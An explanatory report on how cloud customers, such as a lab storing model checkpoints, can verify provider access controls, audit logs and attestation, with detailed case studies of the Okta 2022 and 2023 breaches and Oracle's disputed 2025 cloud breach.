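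Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets Azure customers decide whether a support engineer may access their data. An engineer who cannot solve a problem with the usual tools requests temporary extra rights through an internal system. If the work requires direct access to customer data, Microsoft asks the customer for approval, and the request expires if nobody answers within four days. The service covers Azure's virtual machines and storage, but Directions on Microsoft (2026) notes that an administrator must first enable it for the whole organisation.

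The Azure records show when someone created, approved or denied a request, and when a request expired. They show that an engineer had permission, but not what the engineer then read. For Microsoft's office services, the audit log also includes the engineer's actions, according to *Customer Lockbox*, guidance from Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD.

Both companies make exceptions for emergencies. Google may approve a request automatically during an urgent outage, but it logs the request as automatically approved. Microsoft sends no Lockbox request in an emergency, which can include investigating a security incident. It also sends none when it receives a legal demand for data, or when an engineer sees customer data by accident, for example while capturing network traffic to find a fault. After a break-in at Microsoft, its investigators could therefore open a lab's files without leaving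 a Lockbox record. That may be necessary for a quick investigation, but the lack of a request does not prove that nobody accessed the data.

Google's exclusions for the staff-access log also apply to approvals. An intruder who bypasses the approval system will not trigger a request either.

Customers can also encrypt their data with a key they control. Google's Key Access Justifications then attaches a reason to each request Google's systems make for the key, and the customer can refuse the request. If the key is held outside Google, the customer has its own record of the requests. However, Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* includes a broad code that can cover automated processing or support work when a technical problem prevents a more precise one. To avoid outages, Google recommends allowing this code, but a customer who does so approves some requests without knowing what they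 are for.

### Servers without staff access

AWS takes a different approach with Nitro, the purpose-built cards, security chip and small hypervisor that underlie its modern rented servers. AWS says that nobody can log in to a Nitro host, read a virtual machine's memory, or read customer data on encrypted disks. Engineers maintain the hosts through a limited set of commands, none of which returns customer data. AWS accepts that, because of these restrictions, its engineers cannot examine a machine where a rare fault occurs and must work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate equipment.

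Nitro gives customers no log of staff access to their servers because it is designed to make such access impossible. AWS does log every maintenance command, including failed attempts, but its own Nitro team creates and manages that log. After a breach, AWS would cite the design as evidence that its staff could not have read the server's memory. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the hosts were built and run as described.

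AWS hired the security company NCC Group to examine the design. Redford and Kuan (2023) assessed seven claims in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, the French version of NCC Group's report. In addition to the claims above, AWS said that every maintenance command requires authentication and authorisation, that it always logs these commands, and that hosts run only tested and signed software. Redford and Kuan found no gap in the design that would undermine any of the seven claims.

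Redford and Kuan interviewed senior Nitro engineers and read internal documents, which stayed on an AWS system, but did no hands-on testing. Their remit excluded the hypervisor's code, the cards, the physical security of the buildings and a general review of the control services for AWS's rented servers. They say they cannot vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them or confirm that the finished system matches the design. The report is useful evidence that AWS designed the system sensibly, but it could not reveal a mistake in the code or an intruder.

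AWS has since tried to close part of that gap with mathematical proof. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. Mulligan (2025) reports in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS's team wrote about 260,000 lines of computer-checked models and proofs. The proofs show, among other things, that operations on one virtual machine cannot alter another's private state, and that a virtual machine's data stays confidential except for what it is allowed to release.

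The proofs cover every possible sequence of the operations they model, which testing cannot do. But they assume that the hardware and the compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) work correctly. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs so far cover the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The engine is available on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor, so a lab whose GPU servers use other processors does not benefit from it yet. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

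The larger omission for a lab is storage. AWS's claims about Nitro cover servers and the disks attached to them, but S3 is a separate service. A thief could copy checkpoints from S3 without touching a Nitro host.

AWS notes in its description of confidential computing that it has also written the limits on staff access into its service terms. A customer could in principle sue if AWS broke those limits, but AWS holds most of the evidence the customer would need.

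### Attestation

Attestation gives the customer evidence about a particular machine. A typical sequence for a training server would be:

1. As the server starts, protected hardware computes a hash of the software it loads.
2. The hardware signs the hashes, together with a random number from the lab, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
3. The lab checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it intended to run.
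4. If they match, a key service releases the key that decrypts the checkpoint.

AWS sells versions of this for whole virtual machines and for enclaves, which are sealed compartments inside a virtual machine. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* says that customers can connect an enclave to AWS's key service or to another one. The choice affects what the evidence proves, because a lab that uses AWS's service trusts AWS to withhold the key from the wrong software. If the lab runs its own key service, it makes that decision itself and keeps the record.

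The value of a signed statement also depends on who signs it. AWS signs the statements for its own enclaves, so they are weak evidence in a dispute over whether AWS's systems were sound. On some processors with encrypted virtual machines, the signature can be traced to the chip maker, which gives the lab evidence from a party other than the provider.

An attestation proves which software started, but not what the software did later or who used it. If a thief exploits a flaw in an approved program, the hashes stay the same. The lab also has to collect attestations while its servers are running, because it cannot get one from a machine it released three weeks ago.

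Because most of the weights are in GPU memory during training, the GPU has to attest to its own state too, and its connection to the main processor has to be encrypted. Rama (2024) reported that AWS and Nvidia were developing a joint system for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and that AWS's own AI chip, the second-generation Trainium, would support the same end-to-end encrypted path.

Researchers have recently shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some of these hardware protections. The provider controls the building, so customers who rely on attestation must still trust the provider.

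### A forged token as a test

A provider's records can all be accurate even when a checkpoint has been stolen. Suppose a thief forges a token, as the intruders did in the 2023 theft of email from Microsoft, and uses it to download the checkpoint in a researcher's name. The staff-access log has no entry and nobody asks for approval, since no member of staff was involved. The host design makes no difference, because the request arrives through the same interface as any other. The training servers still attest to the software the lab installed.

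Attestation could still have protected the checkpoint if the lab had encrypted it itself and released the key only to attested servers. The thief would then have had an unreadable file, unless the thief could also use the forged token to obtain the key.

### What a hash chain detects

Logs are useful only if nobody has changed them. A hash chain makes changes visible by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next one. Take a storage log with three entries, where H is the hash function:

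| Entry | Event | Chain value |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 09:00, the training job saves a checkpoint | C1 = H(E1, start value) |
| E2 | 09:02, an internal account reads the checkpoint | C2 = H(E2, C1) |
| E3 | 09:10, the training job saves its settings | C3 = H(E3, C2) |

If someone later deletes E2, an auditor who follows the chain will calculate H(E3, C1). The result differs from the stored C3, because the original calculation used C2.

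Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating C3 after the deletion. They can also cut off the end, because E1 alone is a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genetic designs for biosecurity risks, addresses the same weakness in the system's audit log. It notes that a privileged intruder's rewrite is detectable only if an outside party holds the latest chain value. The table shows the difference this makes if the lab received the original C3 before the change.

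| What happened to the 09:02 entry | Chain checked on its own | Chain checked against the lab's copy of C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deleted it | Fails | Fails |
| Someone deleted it and recalculated C3 | Passes | Fails |
| Someone deleted it and everything after it | Passes | Fails |
| The system never recorded it | Passes | Passes |

In the last case, C3 was H(E3, C1) from the start. The lab's copy matches the log, and the log is wrong.

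AWS uses a chain of signed digest files for CloudTrail. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* explains that every hour the service delivers a digest file containing the hashes of that hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest. A customer can therefore detect a changed or missing file, and can also show that AWS delivered no log files in a given period. However, AWS signs the digests with its own key, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for logging what AI agents do, objects that this safeguard fails if AWS is a party to the dispute.

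The objection is right about what AWS puts into the log, but less convincing about later changes, at least if the lab copies each digest to a system outside AWS. AWS could sign a new version of an old digest, but the lab would then have two conflicting versions, both signed by AWS.

### Secure Logging as a Service

Zawoad and colleagues designed Secure Logging as a Service on the assumption that a provider might lie after a crime. The system collects logs on the host and stores them centrally, so they survive when a customer shuts down a virtual machine. It encrypts sensitive fields, such as the user and the destination address, with a key for investigating agencies, then links the entries in a hash chain.

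At the end of each day the provider publishes a signed proof, a compact summary that lets an auditor test whether a given entry was in that day's log. Other providers can keep copies, so one honest provider is enough to preserve the original. The researchers tried two kinds of summary in a prototype on the OpenStack cloud software. One was fast but could wrongly indicate that an entry was in the log, with an error rate of 1 or 2 per cent in the settings they tested. The other avoided such errors but took longer to compute as the log grew.

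Zawoad and colleagues' design prevents a provider from altering a log undetected after publishing the proof. However, they assume that the provider is honest when it publishes. An intruder inside its systems could remove an entry at noon, and the evening's proof would confirm the edited log. Publishing proofs more often would leave less time for such edits.

Recent research has made similar protection practical on servers that customers run. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system unrelated to Amazon's Nitro. It computes an authentication code for each event as it happens, then immediately overwrites the secret key it used. An intruder who later gains full control of the server cannot forge codes for the entries that recorded the break-in. Entries made after the intruder gains control have no protection.

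Under heavy load, the earlier systems that Zhao and colleagues tested lost between 31 and 98 per cent of their log data, while theirs lost almost none. A busy training server could have a log that passes every check but lacks most of the events. The method also assumes that the intruder cannot read the secret from the operating system's memory before taking over the server, but an intruder in the hypervisor might be able to.

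### What auditors can add

An independent auditor can inspect systems that a provider won't show its customers, without passing one tenant's data to another. Microsoft relies on this for access that Lockbox doesn't cover, saying that SOC 2 audits validate its controls. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines whether a company's security controls are suitably designed and, in the fuller version, whether they worked over a period of months. The auditors test samples, so they might check that managers approved a selection of emergency logins, but they would not normally find out who read one lab's checkpoint on a particular night.

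Audits also become outdated. AWS (2026) lists two of its own technical papers, its service terms and NCC Group's review as evidence for Nitro's security. NCC Group's review, the only outside assessment on the list, is three years old and did not cover the hypervisor's code.

After a breach, a lab needs an answer to a narrower question, such as whether any internal account or system read certain files between two dates. An examiner whom both sides trust could search the provider's records and report only the answer, which would address most of the objection about other tenants. The examiner could first test the records by having someone read a marked file through an internal route and checking whether the read was recorded. A lab that uses NIST's reference architecture to plan its questions for a provider could ask for the right to such a search before signing, while it still has some bargaining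 power.

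## How Okta's customers found its 2023 breach

Many companies pay an outside firm, called an identity provider, to check who their employees are. When an employee opens the company's email or logs in to its rented servers, the application sends the employee's browser to the identity provider. The provider checks the password and usually a second factor, such as a physical key, then returns a signed statement of who the person is, and the application accepts it. An intruder with administrator rights at the identity provider can create users and change how people sign in, and so get into the connected applications. The intruder could steal a lab's checkpoints this way without breaking into the lab's network or its cloud, and the cloud's logs would show a valid sign-in.

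Okta is an identity provider that had more than 18,000 customers in 2023. That autumn an intruder stole files from its customer support system and used them to take over administrators' sessions at five customers. At least four of the five noticed before Okta told them, much as the State Department had noticed the theft of its email before Microsoft did.

### What was in the support files

After someone signs in, the browser receives a session token and sends it with every later request, so the person doesn't have to sign in again. Like the forged tokens in the Microsoft theft, a session token works for anyone who has a copy, until it expires or the service revokes it.

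Okta's support staff often ask a customer with a technical problem for a HAR file, which records the traffic between a browser and a website. The file can contain working session tokens, and the person who uploads it is often an administrator.

The intruder reached these files through a service account, which is meant for programs rather than people, and had access from 28 September to 17 October 2023. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), writes that the account's username and password were stored in an Okta employee's personal Google account, which the employee had used on a work laptop. Bradbury thinks the intruder most likely broke into that Google account or one of the employee's own devices.

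### What the customers saw

The password manager company 1Password was the first to report a problem. On 29 September a member of its IT team received an automatic email about a list of Okta administrators that the team member had not requested. According to 1Password's *Security Incident report* (2023), an intruder had used that person's session to request the list and to alter and activate a connection that let 1Password's Google system act as a second identity provider. Someone who controls a second identity provider can impersonate a company's users. 1Password removed the connection over the weekend, and the intruder's attempt to sign in through it on 2 October failed.

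1Password had told Okta about the activity on 29 September, but both companies looked for the cause at 1Password. Okta suspected malware or phishing there. It also gave 1Password logs from the support system, which recorded Okta's support engineer opening the HAR file only after the attack. To check that such logs were reliable, 1Password downloaded the file from the support case, and the logs recorded the download. 1Password therefore ruled out the engineer and turned to the laptop its employee had used to create the file. A malware scan found nothing, but on 19 October 1Password still considered an infected laptop the most likely cause.

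BeyondTrust, a security company, had better clues. On 2 October one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file at Okta's request. Within 30 minutes someone was using the administrator's session from an address in Malaysia, although there was no record of a sign-in from that address. BeyondTrust allowed only company-managed devices to open Okta's administration pages, so Okta's service blocked the intruder. The intruder then sent commands through Okta's programming interface, which that rule did not cover, and created an account named "svc_network_backup" to look like BeyondTrust's real service accounts. BeyondTrust's monitoring raised an alert, and its staff disabled the account before the intruder could use it.

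BeyondTrust (2023) explains how the company traced the problem to Okta. The administrator used a phishing-resistant sign-in method, and the company found no malware on the administrator's systems. That left the HAR file, which BeyondTrust creates only in exceptional cases. On 3 October, BeyondTrust asked Okta's support staff to alert their security team, and it repeated its suspicions in calls on 11 and 13 October. Okta's deputy security chief, Charlotte Wylie, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023) that Okta at first believed the alert did not result from a breach of its own systems.

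The table combines the companies' accounts of the five hijacked sessions.

| Customer | First sign | Customer told Okta | Customer learned of Okta's breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | An email about a report nobody had requested | 29 September | 20 October |
| BeyondTrust | A session in Malaysia without a sign-in | 2 October | 19 October |
| Unnamed | Suspicious activity, not described | 12 October | Not published |
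| Unnamed | Not published | No report known | Okta notified it on 18 October |
| Cloudflare | Misuse of two employees' Okta accounts | After it noticed on 18 October | More than 24 hours after it noticed |

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was attacked after Okta thought it had contained the breach. Okta had disabled the service account on 17 October and revoked the tokens in every stolen file it knew about. The next day it discovered that its logs were missing the last hours of the intruder's access, because the support system had delivered those entries late. Okta searched again, found more stolen files, and revoked their tokens on 19 October. Cloudflare's token was probably in one of these files.

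This would also explain a disagreement about dates. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) write in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the intruder could still enter Okta's support system on 18 October, a day later than Bradbury says. An intruder who had downloaded the token on the 17th could have used it on the 18th without returning to the support system.

### Why Okta's first search missed the downloads

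Okta investigated for 14 days without finding the downloads in its logs, although the support system had recorded them. When someone opens a file from within a support case, the system logs an event linked to that file. The intruder instead used a separate Files tab, where a download produces a different type of event with a different record number. Okta first examined access to the support cases and the logs linked to them, so it missed these download events.

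1Password's test had the same weakness. Its staff downloaded the file from the support case and confirmed that the log recorded downloads made that way, but the intruder had used the other route. A customer that tests a provider's log learns only about the route it tries, and 1Password had no reason to know of a second one.

On 13 October, BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address the intruder had used. This let Okta correct its search by looking for all events from that address, whatever their type, and on 16 October it found the service account. This worked because the intruder had used the same address for the support system and for BeyondTrust's Okta account. If the intruder had used a different address for each victim, they might have stayed hidden longer.

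Okta may already have had the IP address that led it to the service account. BeyondTrust saw the Malaysian session on 2 October in log entries that Okta's own service had produced, though Bradbury does not say whether that session used the same address. Okta might have ended its search earlier by comparing the addresses in the first two customers' reports with those in the support system's log.

### From 134 customers to nearly all

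Okta's statements about how many customers the breach affected changed several times.

| Date in 2023 | What Okta said |
|---|---|
| 20 October | A "very, very small subset" of more than 18,000 customers |
| By 24 October | It had notified about 1 per cent of customers, or roughly 170 |
| 3 November | The intruder had taken files belonging to 134 customers and hijacked sessions at five |
| 29 November | The intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of all users of the support system |

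Okta last revised its findings after publishing its November account, when its staff recreated the reports the intruder had run in the support system. One recreated report was much smaller than the file the intruder had downloaded. When staff removed the report's filters, its size came close to the download size in the log, and they realised that the intruder had taken the full list of users. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) dates the report to 15:06 UTC on 28 September, the first day of the intrusion.

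The list covered customers of Okta's two main product lines, except those in two US government environments that used a separate support system. For most users, it held only a name and an email address. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) reported their share as nearly 97 per cent, but the statement on Okta's website now gives 99.6 per cent.

A list of names is far less dangerous than a session token, but many of the people on this one were Okta administrators, and 6 per cent of Okta's customers did not require a second factor for administrators. At those customers, an attacker could have used a fake message to get an administrator's password and logged in with that alone.

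Okta also hired the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg to check its findings. The firm found no evidence of further malicious activity, and Okta offered the report to customers and partners.

### The screenshots of 2022

Okta's customers had learned of an earlier intrusion from the intruders. On 22 March 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ published screenshots taken on the computer of a support engineer at Sitel, a contractor that handled some of Okta's customer support. The intrusion had happened two months earlier.

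Okta had detected part of the breach at the time. At 23:18 UTC on 20 January it received an alert that someone had tried to add a new password to the engineer's Okta account. It suspended the account 70 minutes later and sent Sitel the signs of intrusion it had found. Sitel hired a forensic firm, which finished its report on 10 March. Okta received a summary on 17 March and the full report only after the screenshots had appeared.

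According to Cloudflare (2022), the company learned of an earlier Okta breach from a tweet. An employee alerted the security team eight minutes after the tweet appeared, and the team saw a colleague's email address in one of the screenshots. The team searched Cloudflare's own copy of its Okta logs, which it collected every five minutes and kept for longer than Okta's 90 days. It then compared the password resets in those logs with the notification emails in its Google mail logs, because it was not sure how far it could trust Okta's records after the breach. As a precaution, Cloudflare reset the passwords of all 144 employees who had changed a password or second factor since 1 December. Almost four hours after Cloudflare asked, Okta confirmed that it had found no relevant activity.

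Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) explains why the company did not tell customers in January. Okta said it knew only that it had stopped an attempt to take over one account and that its contractor, Sitel, had hired investigators, and it did not recognise a risk to its customers. It accepted that it was responsible for Sitel and should have pressed it harder for information. The original version read, "We want to acknowledge that we made a mistake," according to CyberScoop's *Lack of speedy notification was ‘a mistake,’ Okta says*. The copy now on Okta's website calls it "an error".

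These reasons explain Okta's silence in January better than its silence in March. Okta (2022) conceded that it should have moved faster once it had the summary, and it still had not told customers five days later, when Lapsus$ revealed the breach. According to The Record's *Sitel blames Okta breach on ‘legacy’ network from acquisition*, Sitel says it wrote to possibly affected clients on 21 January, so Okta's contractor had apparently sent some kind of warning while Okta sent none. Amit Yoran, whose security company Tenable was an Okta customer, wondered whether Okta would have disclosed anything without the screenshots, according to CRN's *‘Two Months Is Too Long’*.

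In 2022, Okta first gave a worst case of 366 affected customers. This included every customer whose Okta account any Sitel engineer had opened in five days, even for legitimate work. By April, Okta (2022) had established that the intruder controlled one computer for 25 minutes and looked at two customers' accounts. The early figure had alarmed more than 360 customers unnecessarily. In 2023, Okta counted only the customers whose stolen files it had found, and nearly all the others later learned that the intruder had their contact details. A provider that doesn't yet know the extent of a breach could give both the number of confirmed victims and the highest possible number.

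### What a usable notice contains

A customer that receives a notice has to search its own records and decide which passwords and keys to replace. For that it needs five things:

- The times of the intrusion, so that it knows which logs to search and can save them before they expire.
- The accounts the intruder used. In 2022 Cloudflare could not tell from Okta's messages whose name would appear in its log if an intruder acted through a support engineer.
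- The intruder's internet addresses, which can reveal activity that a search by event type would miss.
- The files or records the intruder touched, because they determine which secrets have leaked.
- How confident the provider is, which records it searched and where they have gaps.

A notice to BeyondTrust, for instance, could have included the minute the service account downloaded BeyondTrust's HAR file, the IP address of the request, and whether Okta had revoked the token in the file. It could also have included the fact that Okta had only just received the last hours of its logs.

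The table shows grades for Okta's first public notices, *Official Okta Statement on LAPSUS$ Claims* (Bradbury, 2022) and *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (Bradbury, 2023).

| What a customer needs | 22 March 2022 | 20 October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Good: 16 to 21 January | Poor: no dates |
| Accounts | Partial: a contractor's support engineer, not identified | Poor: "a stolen credential" |
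| Addresses | Poor: none, although Okta had given some to Sitel in January | Good: 23 addresses and two browser versions |
| Files or records | Partial: what support engineers could see, not what the intruder saw | Partial: files from recent support cases, with a warning about tokens |
| Confidence | Poor: "has not been breached", while Okta was still identifying affected customers | Poor: "no impact" for anyone Okta had not contacted |

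In 2023, Okta's customers had IP addresses to look for but did not know how far back to search. Wylie declined to tell KrebsOnSecurity how long the intruder had had access, and customers did not get the dates until 3 November. The 2022 notice had told them which week to examine but had not given any IP addresses.

The low marks for confidence do not depend on how the investigations ended. Okta's advice in 2022 that customers need not take any action held up, since the intruder had changed nothing in their accounts. In 2023 Okta's assurance covered customers' "Okta environment" and "support tickets". The stolen list of users arguably did not contradict that assurance, but a customer could easily have understood it to mean that the intruder had taken nothing of theirs. Bradbury wrote that Okta had notified everyone affected, but his timeline mentions alerts only to customers with a registered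 security contact. A customer without one could have taken the lack of a message to mean they were unaffected.

Okta gave affected customers more information privately than it published. In 2022 it gave all 366 a log of what Sitel's staff had done in their accounts, held meetings to explain it, and later shared the forensic report. In 2023 it prepared a customised report for each affected customer. File names and account details belong in such reports, and a provider should not publish them. Dates and addresses reveal little about any one customer and are useful to all of them, including those the provider has wrongly cleared.

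A customer that knows which credentials have leaked must still replace them. Cloudflare set out to replace the thousands of credentials exposed through Okta, but missed those for one token and three service accounts, which it wrongly believed were unused. According to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, an intruder began using them on 14 November 2023. The intruder read internal wiki pages, viewed 120 source code repositories and entered one of Cloudflare's AWS environments, which held no customer data. Cloudflare discovered the intruder on 23 November, five weeks after it detected the first attack.

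## Oracle's denial of a cloud breach in 2025

Okta announced its 2023 breach three weeks after the first customer reported trouble. In March 2025 Oracle, which sells business software and rents out computing power, publicly denied that its cloud had been breached. Within two weeks it was privately telling some customers that a hacker had stolen login details. In the meantime, customers had to judge whether a breach had occurred mostly from samples of the data that the seller had released to attract buyers.

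### From the offer to Oracle's letter

On 20 March 2025, someone using the name rose87168 offered about six million records for sale on BreachForums, a forum where criminals trade stolen data. The seller said the records came from Oracle Cloud's login servers. CloudSEK (2025), a security company that reported the offer the next day, said the data included encrypted passwords and key files, and that more than 140,000 tenants were affected. Trustwave's research team, SpiderLabs, counted 128,466 different domain names in the seller's list of victims.

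The seller first tried to extort $20 million from Oracle, according to SecurityWeek's *Oracle Confirms Cloud Hack*. The seller then offered the records to anyone in exchange for money or zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Companies on the list could also pay to have their records removed.

CloudSEK alerted Oracle on 21 March. Oracle replied publicly the same day: "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud." It added that the published credentials were not for Oracle Cloud and that no Oracle Cloud customer had lost any data.

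The seller then produced evidence. The Internet Archive had saved a copy of a text file containing the seller's email address, dated 1 March, from a login server with "oraclecloud" in its web address. This strongly suggests the seller could write files to the server. On 25 March the seller released a sample of 10,000 lines, and CloudSEK's *Validating the Breach Oracle Cloud Denied* found data from more than 1,500 organisations in it. The seller also released a long recording of what appeared to be an internal Oracle meeting.

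Several organisations told BleepingComputer anonymously that the names and email addresses in their records were correct, according to ChannelE2E's *Customers Validate Exposed Oracle Data Amid Breach Denial*. Some Oracle Cloud customers told SecurityWeek the same.

By 2 April, Oracle had told clients that a hacker had stolen old login credentials, and told some that the FBI and the security company CrowdStrike were investigating, according to Reuters' *Oracle tells clients of second recent hack, log-in data stolen*, which cites Bloomberg. Customers told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that Oracle gave these notices only orally.

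Oracle began to write to customers on 7 April. SecurityWeek's *Oracle Faces Mounting Criticism as It Notifies Customers of Hack* quotes the email, in which Oracle made these points:

- Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), its current cloud platform, "has NOT experienced a security breach".
- Nobody had entered an OCI customer's environment, seen or stolen OCI customer data, or interrupted an OCI service.
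- A hacker did obtain and publish user names from "two obsolete servers that were never part of OCI".
- The passwords on those servers were encrypted or hashed, so the hacker had no usable passwords and could not reach any customer's environment or data.

Oracle also forwarded the email to CSO Online, so it was willing to defend this account in public.

### What Oracle counted as its cloud

Oracle's March denial used only the broader-sounding name "Oracle Cloud", but its April email treated that name and OCI as the same thing. The difference matters because Oracle also ran an older generation of cloud services. In *Oracle attempt to hide serious cybersecurity incident from customers*, Beaumont (2025) argued that the breach had affected these older services, which Oracle had renamed Oracle Classic. Oracle could then deny a breach of "Oracle Cloud" even though a cloud service it managed had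 been breached, which Beaumont called "wordplay".

Customers had good reason to think the older services were part of Oracle Cloud. In March, Beazley Security found that Oracle Cloud's sign-in page still offered a "Traditional Cloud Account", which led to login servers that appeared to belong to the same family as the one in the seller's evidence (*Oracle Cloud Infrastructure Client Data Leaked to Cybercrime Forum*, 2025). Anyone who signed in that way would naturally have thought Oracle's denial covered their account.

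Oracle's denial was narrower than its own definition of a security incident. *Information Security Incident Response*, an Oracle policy, defines an incident as an event that causes an actual or potential loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in systems and data that Oracle manages. The definition applies even if a server is obsolete, and regardless of which product it belongs to. If Oracle managed the two servers, the theft of user names from them was a security incident.

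Oracle's distinction between the older servers and OCI was useful to some customers. If the older servers had no connection to OCI, a company that used only OCI had nothing to replace, and a vague warning about "Oracle Cloud" would have alarmed it for no reason. But Oracle could have reassured these customers and warned the others by saying in March that someone had broken into older login servers and that OCI was separate. Instead, it denied a breach of "Oracle Cloud", a name both groups recognised, which gave customers of the older services false reassurance.

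A lab that rents GPU servers could guard against this in its contract. It could require notice of a breach in any system that stores its data or checks its users' identities, including retired or renamed systems, rather than only in a named product.

### Why records from 2025 mattered

Oracle reportedly told some customers that the breach involved a "legacy environment" that had been out of use for eight years. If so, most of the stolen passwords would have been harmless, because people would have changed them or left their jobs since 2017. A record created in 2025 would mean the system had still been taking in data and the thief might have current credentials.

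Second-hand reports of Oracle's position disagreed on the age of the data. CybelAngel's *Our Investigation of the Oracle Cloud Data Leak [Flash Report]* cites an unnamed source who said Oracle considered the data at least 16 months old. By that account, some records could date from as late as about the end of 2023, six years after the system had supposedly gone out of use.

Some of the leaked data was old. Trustwave examined a user record whose password was due to expire in May 2018. But that record could still have come from a running system, since directories often keep accounts that nobody uses any more.

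Cyro Cyber's *Oracle Allegedly claim breached data is from 2017 and earlier* describes two tests of the leaked data's age. The company found user records with creation dates between August 2024 and February 2025. It also checked the registration dates of the domains on the seller's list and found several that did not exist in 2017. One company on the list registered its domain in August 2018 and was founded that November.

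Neither test is conclusive. Beazley Security also saw entries from 2025 but pointed out that the seller might have forged them. The list of domains isn't a reliable list of customers either, because it includes Trustwave, which says it does not use that Oracle service. Perhaps a Trustwave employee had an account on another company's Oracle system, such as a supplier portal. That would explain why Trustwave is listed, but it wouldn't explain how data from 2017 could include newer domains, because nobody can open an account with an email address at a domain that doesn't exist yet. The 2017 date can be right only if the seller added those domains to the list.

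The sign-in page that Beazley Security tried is better evidence, because it came from Oracle rather than the seller. The Internet Archive also saved a page from the disputed login server on 17 February 2025, which shows the server was online then. Together with the customers' confirmations, this evidence makes it likely that the thief took real data from a system that was still running. It doesn't show how many of the six million records were current.

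How the intruder got in is also uncertain. CloudSEK suspected a known flaw in Oracle's login software (CVE-2021-35587), which the seller claimed to have used. CybelAngel's source instead described a 2020 Java exploit. The source said that the intruder was inside by January 2025, that Oracle learned of a possible breach in late February, and that it removed the intruder in early March. If that is right, Oracle had known of a possible breach for about three weeks when it issued its denial.

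### Checking a leaked sample

A customer without the provider's logs can still compare leaked records with its own staff directory. If a lab obtained a few lines of the sample that contain its name, some matches would be much more informative than others.

| What the lab finds | What it can conclude |
|---|---|
| Its domain name is on the seller's list | Very little, as the Trustwave case shows |
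| Names and email addresses match its staff | The data is real, but may come from an earlier leak or a public website |
| The record contains the internal identifier that Oracle gave the lab's account | The data probably came from Oracle's directory |
| An employee who joined in January 2025 appears | Someone copied the data after that employee's account was created |
| An employee whose account the lab deleted in December 2024 appears | The copy is older than the deletion, or the provider kept deleted accounts |

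The third check was possible in this case because the record that Trustwave examined included a field for the tenant's identifier. The last two checks can date a theft to within a few weeks if the lab hires often and records when it opens and closes accounts. They would also have let a customer test the claim about 2017 without trusting Oracle or the seller, since a single genuine record of someone hired in 2024 would have refuted it.

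Few customers could do this. The 10,000 lines in the sample covered about 1,500 organisations, or a little over 1 per cent of the domains on the list, and made up one in 600 of the records for sale. The other listed organisations could not conclude anything from their absence from the sample, and had no lawful way to see their own records without Oracle's help. Even a perfect match with the sample would not show what else the thief had copied.

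### Replacing credentials during a denial

Customers usually respond to a theft of login details by replacing every password. Oracle denied the breach and did not announce that it had removed the intruder, so it was hard for customers to know whether this would work. Beazley Security warned that the intruder might still be in the login system and could steal the new passwords too. It therefore told customers to start with any password or secret that they also used elsewhere.

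Oracle's assurance about the passwords was also weaker than it sounded. Nobody can read a password directly from its hash, but a thief can hash millions of guesses and look for a match. Trustwave found hashes made with MD5, an old method that computers can run very quickly. The seller admitted failing to crack the passwords and asked other criminals for help. Max Solonski, a security expert who had received a copy of Oracle's email, pointed out that somebody might still succeed and that user names alone could count as customer data.

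The seller also claimed to have logged in to a victim's environment. Information Age's *Is Oracle just lying* mentions alleged proof of this, which would contradict Oracle's email if genuine.

Customers that signed in to Oracle through their own identity provider had different risks, depending on the standard they used:

- With SAML, Oracle holds a public key that lets it check the customer's signed statements. A thief with that key could not forge a statement. A thief who also had Oracle's private decryption key might be able to read encrypted ones.
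- With OpenID Connect, Oracle may hold a secret that it shares with the customer's identity provider. A thief with this secret could pose as Oracle Cloud and might obtain valid sessions, so Beazley Security advised customers to replace it.

CISA also told organisations to search their scripts, templates and source code for passwords and keys. Programmers often write them directly into these files, where they are easy to forget and can give an intruder access for a long time. CISA told organisations to watch their sign-in logs for unusual activity too, especially by administrators, service accounts and accounts linked to an outside identity provider.

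These logs can reveal someone using a stolen credential, but not the theft itself. A customer that saw nothing unusual in April 2025 might have checked before anyone had cracked its passwords. Customers also needed records going back to at least January, when the intruder may have entered, so those with 90 days of logs had to save them promptly. Oracle's policy makes customers responsible for monitoring their own accounts on its cloud, but they had no logs of the login server behind those accounts.

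### Warnings from CISA and FINRA

CISA issued its advice later in April, after Oracle's email. The notice referred to "potential unauthorized access to a legacy Oracle cloud environment" and called the scope and impact unconfirmed. CISA used Oracle's word "legacy" but, unlike Oracle, described the environment as a cloud. The Record's *CISA warns of potential data breaches caused by legacy Oracle Cloud leak* reported that Oracle did not respond to questions about the notice.

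FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, said in its *Cybersecurity Alert* that it had emailed firms whose domain names appeared in the seller's post and firms that had previously told it they used Oracle. Firms in the second group could have been affected even if the post didn't list them. FINRA also asked firms to check with their suppliers, since a supplier's Oracle account might hold a firm's data. It said it could not confirm the seller's claims.

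Beazley Security checked the seller's list for its own clients and for organisations that Beazley insured, and CloudSEK put a free search tool online. Many organisations could have heard of the possible theft from a regulator, an insurer or a stranger before Oracle wrote to them. All three relied on the seller's list, which contained errors, because only Oracle could say whose records had been on the servers.

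### The lawsuits

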